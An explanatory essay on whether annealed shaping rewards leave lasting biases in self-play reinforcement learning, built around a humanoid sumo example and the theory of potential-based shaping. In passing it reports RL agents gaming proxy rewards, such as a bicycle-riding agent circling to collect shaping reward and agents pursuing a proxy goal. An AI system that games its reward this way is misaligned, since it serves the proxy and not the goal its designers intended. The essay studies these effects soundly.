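# Do annealed shaping rewards leave lasting biases in self-play policies?

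## Shaping rewards, annealing and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and giving it a number, the reward, based on what its actions bring about. In a game, the natural reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss. An untrained agent may win so rarely that it learns nothing from this reward, so designers often add a second one, called a shaping reward, for behaviour that looks useful, such as staying upright or moving towards the opponent. Some designers then anneal the shaping reward, reducing its weight to zero during training so that only winning counts by the end.

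The example here is based on a sumo game from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). Two simulated humanoid wrestlers, each with 17 powered joints, try to push each other out of a round ring. The winner received +1000, the loser −1000, and both received −1000 for a draw. The original game also counted a knockdown as a win, but the example leaves that out, so pushing the opponent out of the ring is the only way to win.

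### Policies, returns and values

At every time step the wrestler receives the state, which describes its own joint angles and speed, the opponent's position, and the distance to the edge. It then picks an action, in this case a set of forces for its joints. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network that gives probabilities over actions, so the wrestler may sometimes lunge and sometimes wait in the same state.

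One bout is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Bansal and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a 1000-point win counts for about 367 points when it is 200 steps away. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its current policy. A wrestler with its heels on the rim and an opponent leaning on it is in a low-value state. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions for a single agent and then extends them to several. A value depends on the reward as well as the policy, so if the designer changes what the wrestler earns, the same stance at the same spot has a different value.

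The game's own reward, paid only for the outcome, is the sparse reward. Anything the designer adds for behaviour along the way is shaping.

### Why wins alone teach a beginner nothing

A new wrestler has random parameters and sends more or less random forces to its joints, so it falls over. To win, it would have to stand, walk to the opponent, keep contact and go on pushing, and it gets no reward until the end of that sequence. If, as a toy calculation, the sequence took only 50 movements and each random movement had a 50% chance of being suitable, the probability of completing it would be one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

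So two untrained agents keep drawing, and each gets −1000 every time. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual, so when every bout scores the same, it has no basis for favoring one action over another. Bansal and colleagues called the chance of winning by random actions "minuscule" in most of their games, because winning requires basic motor skills such as walking.

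How bad this can get is clearest in a model small enough to solve on paper. In the one that Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed, the agent chooses a single number and earns a reward for landing near a target. If the reward is dense, meaning that it is informative at any distance, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. If it is sparse, a narrow bump around the target, then in the simplest version of the model the time grows roughly as

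e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance, measured in widths of the bump (as blurred by the agent's own random exploration). By this formula, starting six widths away instead of three multiplies the learning time by more than a hundred thousand. And once effort carries a cost, the agent can settle on making no effort at all, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. The model has one decision per episode and no opponent, so it gives no estimate for wrestling. It does explain why waiting longer is a poor remedy for a beginner that never wins.

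Shaping gets round the problem by rewarding the early parts of the sequence. In humanoid sumo, Bansal and colleagues gave a reward of +5 per step while the body's centre was high enough off the ground and −5 otherwise, then subtracted the distance from the middle of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. None of these terms rewards pushing, but wrestlers that can stand near the middle will run into each other. Some of those collisions put one of them outside the ring, and from then on there are wins and losses to compare.

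Other designers have paid for other things. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, rewarded their sumo agents for moving towards the opponent as well as for staying central. The reward table for a boxing robot in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) has terms for facing the opponent and closing the distance, next to +30 for a win and −30 for a loss. All of these are guesses about what good fighting involves. (One special form, potential-based shaping, pays only for changes in a score attached to states, and it has theorems of its own.)

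Making the game easier at first can also help an untrained agent learn, without shaping the reward. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an online strategy game in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. Their untrained agent rarely came across the base, so they kept the win/loss reward unchanged and placed the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart at first, widening the gap over five stages to 17 to 28 cells.

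### The annealing schedule

The usual schedule mixes the two rewards with a single weight, a:

reward = a × shaping + (1 − a) × outcome

The weight a starts at 1, falls linearly to 0 at iteration T, when shaping ends, and stays there. Until then, the weight at iteration t is a = 1 − t/T. An iteration is one round of collecting bouts and updating the policy.

The following two bouts use invented but plausible numbers and no discounting. In the first, a cautious wrestler stays near the middle of the ring for 100 steps, earning 4 points of shaping reward per step, and then loses when its opponent shoves it out of the ring. In the second, a bold wrestler charges immediately and wins after 50 steps, but earns only 3 points per step because it strays further from the middle.

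| | Shaping total | Outcome | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, loses | 400 | −1000 | 400 | −300 | −1000 |
| Bold, wins | 150 | +1000 | 150 | 575 | 1000 |

For the cautious bout at a = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −300. At the start of training, the long defeat earns more reward than the quick victory. Once a drops below 8/9, the quick victory earns more, and it does so for the rest of training. With T = 500, the setting that Bansal and colleagues used for sumo, this change happens around iteration 56.

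The amount of training left after shaping ends varies a great deal. Bansal and colleagues report that the dense reward lasted for only 10–15% of training in a typical run. Huang and colleagues used the same straight-line rule but set T to 1,000 iterations in both of their games. Their sumo agents trained for up to 2,000 iterations, so half of a full run came after shaping ended. Their other game, a race to a line behind the opponent, stopped at 1,000, which left almost no training on the sparse reward alone. People describe both designs as annealed to zero, but only the sumo agents had much time to correct, through winning and losing, what they had learned from shaping.

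### Self-play and the opponent pool

In self-play, the wrestler's opponent is a copy of itself, either the current one or one from earlier in training. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes self-play methods as learning for themselves which examples to train on. As the wrestler improves, so does its opponent, and the bouts get harder about as fast as the wrestler can handle. Researchers call this progression from easy to hard a curriculum.

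A simple argument suggests that an agent learns the most from an equal opponent. If an episode succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is only about 0.01 when p = 0.01. *GenEnv* (2025) derives the same expression, up to a constant, for the strength of the learning signal in agents built on language models. The argument is a rule of thumb. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses a related argument but cautions that it does not prove that learning is fastest at p = 0.5.

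It also follows from this argument that equal skill helps in self-play only when somebody wins. Two equally helpless wrestlers draw every bout, so each one's p is close to 0. An agent that learns by self-play may therefore still need shaping at the start.

An opponent pool is a store of earlier policies from which the trainer draws opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways of drawing from it. The simplest uses only the latest copy, while fictitious self-play draws evenly from the whole history. Bansal and colleagues introduced a rule between these two, which uses a threshold δ to limit how old the opponents can be. With δ = 0.5, a wrestler at iteration 1,000 meets versions of itself from iterations 500 to 1,000.

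Playing old opponents keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat styles that its newer opponents don't use. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that many games against much weaker players teach the agent little. One remedy is to draw each opponent with probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent, which favours evenly matched opponents.

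Whether a pool of saved opponents is worth using seems to depend on the game. Bansal and colleagues found that training only against the newest opponent let one side get far ahead of the other. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, the better of two learning methods won 43.5% of games against a fixed scripted player after training against current copies of itself, and 40.6% after training against a pool of saved copies. Straka and colleagues trained their agent without a pool, and it beat the strongest human players of its game.

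### Equilibrium and exploitability

A single agent's best policy is the one with the highest expected return, but when two agents play each other, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. Game theory therefore uses a different standard, the Nash equilibrium (or just "equilibrium"), which is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If one player always chooses rock, the other should always choose paper, but then the first should switch to scissors, and so on. No fixed choice is therefore stable. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

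Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. It is the average gain of an opponent that knows the policy and plays the best possible reply, called a best response, playing each side in half of the games. Against "always rock", the best response is paper, which wins every round, so the exploitability is 1, the maximum. If a player chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, so the exploitability is 0.25. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0.

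In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) say that the learning dynamics of plain self-play in such games generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic if nothing restrains them. But in about 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exact measurement, they found that more elaborate game-theoretic methods did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient learners that limited each update and kept some randomness in the policy.

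Nobody can compute an exact best response to a humanoid wrestler. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) develops a practical substitute, which is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. If the opponent finds a way to beat the agent, the agent is exploitable. Otherwise, the agent may be sound, or the opponent may have trained too little.

### How the policy changes when the reward does

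Most of the agents in this literature learn by a policy-gradient method. The wrestler fights a batch of bouts with its current policy. For each action, the method estimates whether the return was better or worse than expected from that state, then shifts the network's parameters slightly to make better actions more likely and worse ones less likely. It then discards the batch and collects a new one. Bansal and colleagues, like Straka and colleagues, used a version called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large steps. With the 2017 setting, if an action that had a probability of 10% turned out well, raising its probability above 12% does not improve the objective any further in that update. When a reaches zero, the method starts to evaluate actions by wins and losses alone, but it continues from the parameters learned with shaping and collects the next batch of bouts with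 that same policy.

Some methods, such as value iteration, would keep no trace of an earlier reward. Value iteration applies to a single agent in a world with finitely many states and fully known rules. It starts with any guess at the value function and corrects it in repeated sweeps. Ding gives the standard proof that each sweep reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the influence of the first guess dies away. Policy-gradient self-play with a neural network has no such general guarantee. A trace need not remain, though, because many small steps in the right direction can also move a policy far from where it began.

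The open question is whether a wrestler that has trained for a long time at a = 0 fights as it would have if trained only on the game's own reward, or whether its policy still depends on which behaviors the designer rewarded at the start.

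## What would count as a lasting bias

*Action Guidance* (Huang, 2020) gives the usual reason for distrusting shaping: agents sometimes learn to maximize the shaped reward instead of the true objective. In Huang's method for real-time strategy games, helper agents learn from shaped rewards while the main agent learns only from the sparse one, so that it ends up "less biased by the shaped rewards". Annealing trains one agent on both rewards in turn, which makes it less clear what "biased" would mean. By the end, the agent is rewarded only for winning, and a habit it keeps from the shaped phase may simply help it win.

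### Comparing runs with different histories

The definition has to be a counterfactual one. Take two groups of training runs with the same game, network, learning method and amount of training, all ending in a long stretch on the sparse reward. The groups differ only in their earlier shaping. If their final policies differ by more than random seeds alone would explain, the shaping has left a lasting bias. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's starting parameters and its random choices.)

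Showing a lasting bias takes groups of runs, because almost any change to a single run, even a new seed, produces a different wrestler. In one of Bansal and colleagues' sumo runs, the humanoids learned to knock each other over with their heads. In another, with the same shaping reward, one wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. So if a wrestler trained with shaping butts heads and one trained without it sidesteps, the difference could easily be luck.

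Chance alone can also produce a statistically significant difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot, identical except for the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper reviewed in the 2017 study had used five seeds or fewer.

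The number of runs needed in each group follows from a standard formula:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the spread of scores from seed to seed. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a spread of about 5 percentage points in language-model training. With that spread, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 99. Wrestlers may vary more or less, but a comparison of two or three runs could reveal only a very large bias.

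"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of iterations on the sparse reward or the same number in total. If shaping lasts for 500 of 2,000 iterations, the shaped wrestler gets 1,500 iterations on the sparse reward. An unshaped wrestler could get 1,500 as well, or the full 2,000. Neither choice is obviously right, and a difference between the wrestlers that appears under only one of them is probably due to unequal training time.

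The cleanest version of this design comes from image recognition. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same parameters. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and then both trained on identical batches of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they disagreed on about 3% of the images. In a longer test with five pairs, the disagreement was still 2.9% after 50,000 shared updates. Mutlu cautions that this doesn't show the disagreement is permanent.

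Self-play can't fully reproduce this design, because two wrestlers with different habits fight different bouts and so produce different training data. The 3% would count as a bias here only if it exceeded the disagreement between networks with the same history but different seeds.

### Four ways for the groups to differ

Some differences are only *slower learning*. If the wrestlers rewarded for staying central are behind at iteration 1,000 but have caught up by iteration 3,000, the shaping delayed them without leaving a lasting bias.

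The groups may also settle on *different but equally strong styles*. For example, one might fight from the middle of the ring while the other circles near the rim. This is a lasting bias, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a strong wrestler.

A *weaker or more exploitable policy* is a worse outcome, but it need not still favor the behavior the old reward encouraged. For example, early training with an effort penalty might leave a wrestler clumsy at turning left, even though the penalty never rewarded clumsy turns.

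*Proxy residue* is narrower. It means that the agent still pursues what earned the removed reward, and that this lowers its chances of winning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to make this precise. It studies agents that learn a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. In its example, a mouse's cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" works about as well as "go to the cheese". The paper calls a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal.

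Training in non-distinguishing situations can never discourage the proxy, because pursuing it there doesn't lower the score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if distinguishing situations are rare enough in training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still come within a small margin of the best possible score. Their agents trained on the true goal throughout, so the theorem is not about annealing, but it gives a reason to look for proxy residue in positions where the best move under the old reward differs from the best move for winning.

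### Hard cases

Suppose a wrestler learned to stand because the shaping rewarded it, and now needs to stand in order to push. Any wrestler that learned to win would also stand, so wrestlers trained with and without the shaping would not differ in this respect. Standing is therefore non-distinguishing and is not evidence of a bias. The way the wrestler stands might be evidence, because the standing bonus became a penalty when the body's centre dropped below a height of 1.0. If a low crouch turned out to be the better fighting stance, and wrestlers trained with the shaping avoided it more than those trained without the shaping, that avoidance would be a candidate for proxy residue.

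A harder case is the wrestler that walks back to the centre of the ring when attacking would win. The shaping reward penalised distance from the centre, so the habit may be left over from it. The wrestler might also retreat because the centre is the safest place in the ring, or because it never learned to finish an attack. To count the retreat as proxy residue, one would have to show that attacking wins more often in bouts restarted from that position, and that wrestlers trained without the centre reward retreat less. If those wrestlers retreat just as much, the retreat is an ordinary mistake.

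The last case is a bonus that is a permanent part of the game's reward. In a penalty-shootout game, also by Bansal and colleagues, the defender earns +1000 for a save and −1000 for a goal, plus +500 if it is still standing after a save (and another +500 for touching the ball). Suppose that standing saves work 70% of the time and diving saves 80%, and ignore the bonus for touching the ball. The standing defender averages 0.7 × 1500 − 0.3 × 1000 = 750 points and the diving defender 600. A defender that stays on its feet, and lets in more goals as a result, is maximizing its current reward, so its preference isn't a lasting bias, though the reward may be poorly chosen. Similarly, a difference between policies trained with annealed shaping and permanent shaping doesn't by itself show a lasting bias, because the two groups finish training on different rewards.

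### What each measure can detect

The obvious test is to have wrestlers from the two groups fight each other. A lopsided win rate shows that one group is stronger against the other, but an even one shows little, because two policies can tie even when one is easier to exploit. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play only ties on average with a player that almost always chooses rock.

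The same thing happens in games that people train agents for. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) matched the champion program of a card game against a rival that searches ahead before it moves. The match was nearly even, with the rival winning 50.5% of the games. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against the champion and 61.9% against the rival (with somewhat different search settings from those in the direct match). Rubin also notes that a win rate from 1,000 games is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Playing more games reduces that error but not the variation between seeds.

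Training an attacker against a frozen policy is therefore the better test for hidden weakness. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the same attacker, with the same settings, on every policy in a comparison. In its experiments on the video game Street Fighter, however, attackers ended up winning between 88% and 100% of rounds against every agent, including the highest-rated one, which left little room for differences to show. *Approximate exploitability* suggests also measuring how much training the attacker needs. A strong chess program with one obscure flaw and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, but the flaw takes far longer to find. Exploitability doesn't measure style, and a high value doesn't show whether the weakness is related to the old reward.

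Counting behaviours can fill that gap. One could record how often each wrestler stands within a metre of the centre, or how soon it makes contact. These counts depend on the opponent, however, so it is better to compare what the wrestlers do from the same set of positions. A count also can't show whether the behaviour makes a wrestler win less often. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) combined several tests for badminton agents trained on the sparse reward. It used win rates between saved versions to check whether the agents improved, and fixed situations to see how their choices changed. Ding then interfered with one learned choice, where to move after a shot, and found that it mattered for winning. A test for proxy residue also needs that last step, which would mean preventing the wrestler from going back to the centre and checking whether it wins more.

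Each of these results comes from a single point in training, and only further training can distinguish slower learning from a lasting difference. Straka and colleagues compared rewards in their strategy game using four pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair shared a seed, and one of them received potential-based shaping on top of the win/loss reward. At 5,000 to 6,000 iterations the shaped agents led by an average of 149 points in Elo, a rating computed from game results, and at 5,000 they won 75% of direct games. By 10,000 iterations the average lead had shrunk to 93 points. Two pairs were level by then (+2 and −1), so shaping had given those agents only a head start. The shaped agents in the other two pairs still led by 152 and 219, and it is not yet known whether those leads would last. The shaping in these runs never ended, so they don't measure what annealed shaping leaves behind, but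 they do show how much the conclusion can depend on the seed and on when training stops.

Equal behaviour can also hide differences that appear with further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a language model that differed only in the last stretch of their initial training, which used either general web text or safety data. After identical fine-tuning, they matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability, but another identical round of training affected them differently. Two groups of wrestlers might likewise fight alike but adapt differently when the ring shrinks. Our definition of a lasting bias concerns the policy, so a trace that stays inside the network does not yet count, though it could become a lasting bias.

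### When the unshaped run learns nothing

The natural control is a wrestler trained on the sparse reward from the start. Humanoid sumo lacks this control because the wrestlers don't learn to win without shaping. Li and colleagues had similar trouble with Street Fighter and trained on a reward for damage instead. Comparing a wrestler trained with shaping to one that hasn't learned to stand would show a large difference, but it would prove only that shaping helps.

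Comparing runs with different shaping rewards can reveal a lasting bias. One group could earn its early reward for staying near the centre and the other for approaching the opponent, with the same reward for standing in both. If the first group still stays closer to the centre after both have trained for a long time on wins and losses, that difference would be a lasting bias. Both groups can follow the same schedule, so unequal training would not explain the difference. However, the comparison will miss any bias the two groups share. If the standing reward makes every wrestler too upright, for example, one would have to vary that reward as well to detect it.

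Some games allow an unshaped control. In the strategy game of Straka and colleagues, for example, starting the bases close together was enough to get learning going without shaping. But the unshaped run isn't a neutral standard. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), an earlier study of that game by two of the same authors, self-play without shaping settled on an aggressive style that experienced defenders could fend off. The agent with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of games against it. This result isn't evidence about annealing, but it shows that a policy can differ from the unshaped one by being better. "Bias" here means any difference that shaping caused, harmful or not.

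### The argument against lasting bias

There is a simple argument that a properly annealed agent should have no lasting bias at all:

1. After annealing, the reward is the game's own.
2. The learner reaches a solution of its current reward from any starting point.
3. All solutions are equivalent.
4. The training opponents reflect the current reward.

Therefore, earlier shaping leaves no trace.

A "solution" in self-play is an equilibrium. Parts of the argument appear in the literature. Huang and colleagues write that after the cut-off in their schedule, "only sparse rewards work". Bansal and colleagues say that their agents' behaviours come mostly from competition, and that they never rewarded many of those behaviours. If all four premises hold, there can be no lasting bias, so finding one would show that at least one premise is false. However, a false premise doesn't necessarily cause a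 bias.

If the final reward were not the game's own, the policy would still be rewarded for some intermediate behaviour at the end of training. By the definition above, the resulting behaviour would be a response to a current incentive. This is easy to check by scoring a recorded bout with the final reward function and seeing whether anything except the outcome changes the total. The defender's standing bonus would change it.

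A learner could have the right reward and still fail to reach a solution. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) make this distinction for single-agent video games in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. The bonus in their method shrinks to zero, but they note that this does not undo the updates it caused or recover the agent that would have resulted from training without it. In sumo, a wrestler with this problem would never lunge from the centre, and so would never fight the bouts that would teach it to. The gap between the groups would stay constant as training continued, an attacker would do better against one group than the other, and making the wrestler lunge for a while might fix the problem.

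If solutions were not equivalent, both groups could reach an equilibrium and still differ. Trained attackers would do equally badly against both groups, but one group would keep fighting from the centre and the other from the rim. In a cooperative game, the sign of such a difference would be that agents do well with partners from their own group and badly with partners from the other, because each group has settled on its own convention.

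Finally, the wrestler might be well adapted to its current opponents, some of which are old copies of itself from the shaped phase. For example, it would keep up a defence against a style that only those copies use. To test for this, one could remove the old copies from the pool in half of the runs and continue training. If the difference between the groups fades in those runs but persists in the rest, the old copies were sustaining it.

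## What the policy-invariance theorems do and do not guarantee

The first premise of the argument against lasting bias is that, after annealing, the reward is the game's own. This is true almost by definition, provided that the shaping weight actually reaches zero and no other added reward remains. The policy-invariance theorems describe when an extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but they mostly concern shaping that never ends.

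### Shaping that cancels out

Potential-based shaping starts with a potential, Φ, which is a number that the designer attaches to every state. In sumo, it might be 100 at the centre of the ring and fall to 0 at the rim. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the wrestler gains points by moving inwards and loses them by moving outwards. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the shaping adds up to

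(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

where Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ that of the next state, and so on. The potentials in between appear twice with opposite signs and cancel (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum). The same happens over any number of steps, n:

shaped return = original return + γⁿ·Φₙ − Φ₀

If play never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term with γⁿ shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ₀. The wrestler can't change where it starts, so shaping takes the same amount off the return of every policy. Likewise, in any later state, shaping lowers the value of every action by that state's potential. If lunging is worth 300 points and waiting 250 in a state with a potential of 40, the shaped values are 260 and 210, and lunging still leads by 50.

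Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves a single agent's optimal policies, whatever potential the designer picks. A poorly chosen potential may still slow learning. They also proved that an added reward of any other form may lead to a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

### Why a standing bonus is different

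Suppose a wrestler walks in a three-step loop. Without discounting, potential-based shaping gives it a total reward of zero, because the gains and losses cancel. A bonus of +5 for each step spent upright gives it 15, and it can repeat the loop to earn more. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recalls a well-known case from the 1990s, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the shaping reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced several such "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based.

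With discounting, a potential-based reward no longer sums to exactly zero around a loop, so a nonzero sum doesn't rule out a potential. A constant bonus at every step, for example, is potential-based. If every state has a potential of −1000 and γ is 0.995, each step earns 0.995 × (−1000) + 1000 = 5 points. The standing term in the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues, however, was +5 for an upright wrestler and −5 for a fallen one. If upright and fallen are treated as two states, the upright state needs a potential of −1000 for staying upright to earn +5, and the fallen state needs +1000 for staying down to earn −5. Falling over would then earn 0.995 × 1000 + 1000 = 1995 points, and getting up would lose as many. The real reward had no such terms, so no potential reproduces it. The penalty for distance from the centre isn't potential-based for a similar reason, since it applies at every step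 the wrestler spends near the rim and not just at the step that took it there.

A designer could reward the same things in potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares this form with the direct one. The direct form gives the state's score as a reward at every step, while the potential-based form rewards improvements in the score. With a potential of 5 for being upright and 0 for being down, the wrestler earns just under 5 points for getting up, loses 5 for falling, and loses 0.025 for each step it stays up, so it gains nothing by standing for longer.

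The direct form is especially problematic in a game that can end. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a paper on reward functions written by language models, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. In the sumo game, standing forever at +5 per step has a discounted value of 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1000 points, the same as winning immediately. If both rewards had equal weight, a wrestler that could stay standing would gain nothing by finishing the bout.

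### From one agent to two

In a game, policy invariance means that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, were the first to extend the single-agent proofs to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved that potential-based shaping is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee this invariance. Their result holds for any number of players, and each player can have a different potential.

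If the shaping is potential-based, every equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. The proof follows the single-agent one. Shaping lowers a player's value in each state by that state's potential, whatever the players do. A player therefore gains or loses the same amount by deviating in either game, so a player with no reason to deviate in one has none in the other.

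For any other shaping, Lu and colleagues proved only that there *may exist* a game whose equilibria it changes. They built one with three states where only one player's choice matters. That player can go straight from state 1 to state 3 or take a detour through state 2. Suppose the shaping gives 5 points per step, the discount factor is 0.995, and the game ends at state 3. The direct route receives 5 points of shaping and the detour receives 5 + 0.995 × 5 = 9.975, a difference of 4.975. If the game's own reward is half that difference, about 2.49, for the direct route and zero for the detour, shaping turns the direct route's 2.49-point advantage into an equal advantage for the detour.

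The construction works because the mathematician chooses the game after seeing the shaping, so it isn't evidence that the standing bonus changes the equilibria of sumo. In a game where the best choice is worth 100 points more than any other, the same 4.975 would make no difference. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based shaping is the part of that set that a designer can use without knowing the task.

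A bonus can change an equilibrium without making the rewarded action more common. If each player in rock-paper-scissors gets an extra 0.3 points whenever it chooses rock, both players still choose rock a third of the time at the new equilibrium, but they choose paper 43% of the time and scissors only 23%. The extra paper makes rock lose just often enough to offset the bonus. This mixture has an exploitability of 0.1 under the original rules, but measuring only how often players choose rock would not reveal the change. The game has only one state, so a potential-based bonus would be the same for all three choices, and the rock bonus is therefore not potential-based. Pham and colleagues use this argument to show that the bonus in their own method is not potential-based.

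### Bouts that end and potentials that change

A sumo bout stops after finitely many steps, so the term γⁿ·Φₙ doesn't vanish. The final state depends on what the wrestlers did, so this term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals that each end the episode. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent receives γ × 1000 for the first goal and 100 + γ × 10 for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

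The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if it stops because of a time limit. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. Without this correction, if a bout stops after 500 steps and the potential is 100 at the centre and 0 at the rim, a wrestler that finishes at the centre keeps 0.995⁵⁰⁰ × 100, or about 8 points, which a wrestler at the rim doesn't get. Grześ shows that in a two-player coordination game cut off after two moves, the leftover term can create an equilibrium that the original game doesn't have.

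Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that if the only reward is for reaching a goal, zeroing the final potential gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return. The agent then cannot tell from its returns how close it came, which was much of the reason for shaping. The researchers therefore keep the non-zero final potentials, accept that the shaped problem may have a different optimum, and train a second learner on the original reward, using the experience that the shaped learner collects. They prove that this second learner converges to the optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions. PPO does not meet this condition because it learns from bouts played by its own current policy.

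The potential may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantees survive if each step uses the potentials that applied when the agent visited the two states:

F = γ·Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of the two visits. Each intermediate potential still appears twice with the same value, so the sum telescopes even if the potential never converges. A designer can therefore anneal potential-based shaping without changing the equilibria at any stage, as long as the outcome has some weight and the weights stay fixed during each bout.

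Wang and colleagues caution that this result does not extend to arbitrary bonuses that change over time, and small departures from the formula can invalidate the guarantee. Behboudian and colleagues found such a mistake in a published method that learned its potential from an expert's advice. The potential depended on the action as well as the state, so the shaping no longer lowered all actions in a state by the same amount. The method's proof corrected for the initial potential instead of the current one. On a grid of four squares, with an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal, the method failed to converge to the optimal policy. The corrected version did converge to it, but learned more slowly than an unshaped agent when the advice was good.

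### Ordinary shaping annealed to zero

The sumo rewards of Bansal and colleagues are not potential-based, so none of these guarantees applied while their shaping was active. But at a = 0 only the sparse outcome reward is left, so the optimal policies and equilibria are those of the sparse reward, however badly the shaping was designed. No theorem is needed to show this, so the invariance theorems are useful mainly to designers who want to leave their shaping on.

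Pham and colleagues use a decaying bonus that rewards an agent for choosing actions that were common in its own best episodes. They prove that once the decay is complete, any fixed policy has the same return with or without the bonus, although the policy changes that the bonus caused earlier remain.

They also bound the damage if a bonus never decays. If the bonus is never larger than B in either direction, the policy that is best for the shaped reward falls short of the true optimum by at most

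2B / (1 − γ)

For a standing term of 5 points and γ = 0.995, the bound is 2000 points. This equals the full difference between losing and winning a sumo bout, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

In the same paper, Pham and colleagues compared permanent shaping, annealed shaping and no shaping on a small single-agent problem, with the bonus reversed so that it favoured the wrong actions. With the bonus permanently on, the agent ended with a normalized score of −0.805. When the bonus decayed to zero over 40 updates, the score was 0.990, against 0.995 for an agent that never had the bonus. Annealing thus removed all but 0.005 of the harm. On ten Atari games, where the bonus was generally helpful, turning off the decay hardly changed the median score (154.9% of the human level instead of 156.6%). Annealing evidently matters most when the shaping is misleading. Neither test included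 an opponent learning alongside the agent.

### When the final reward is not the game's own

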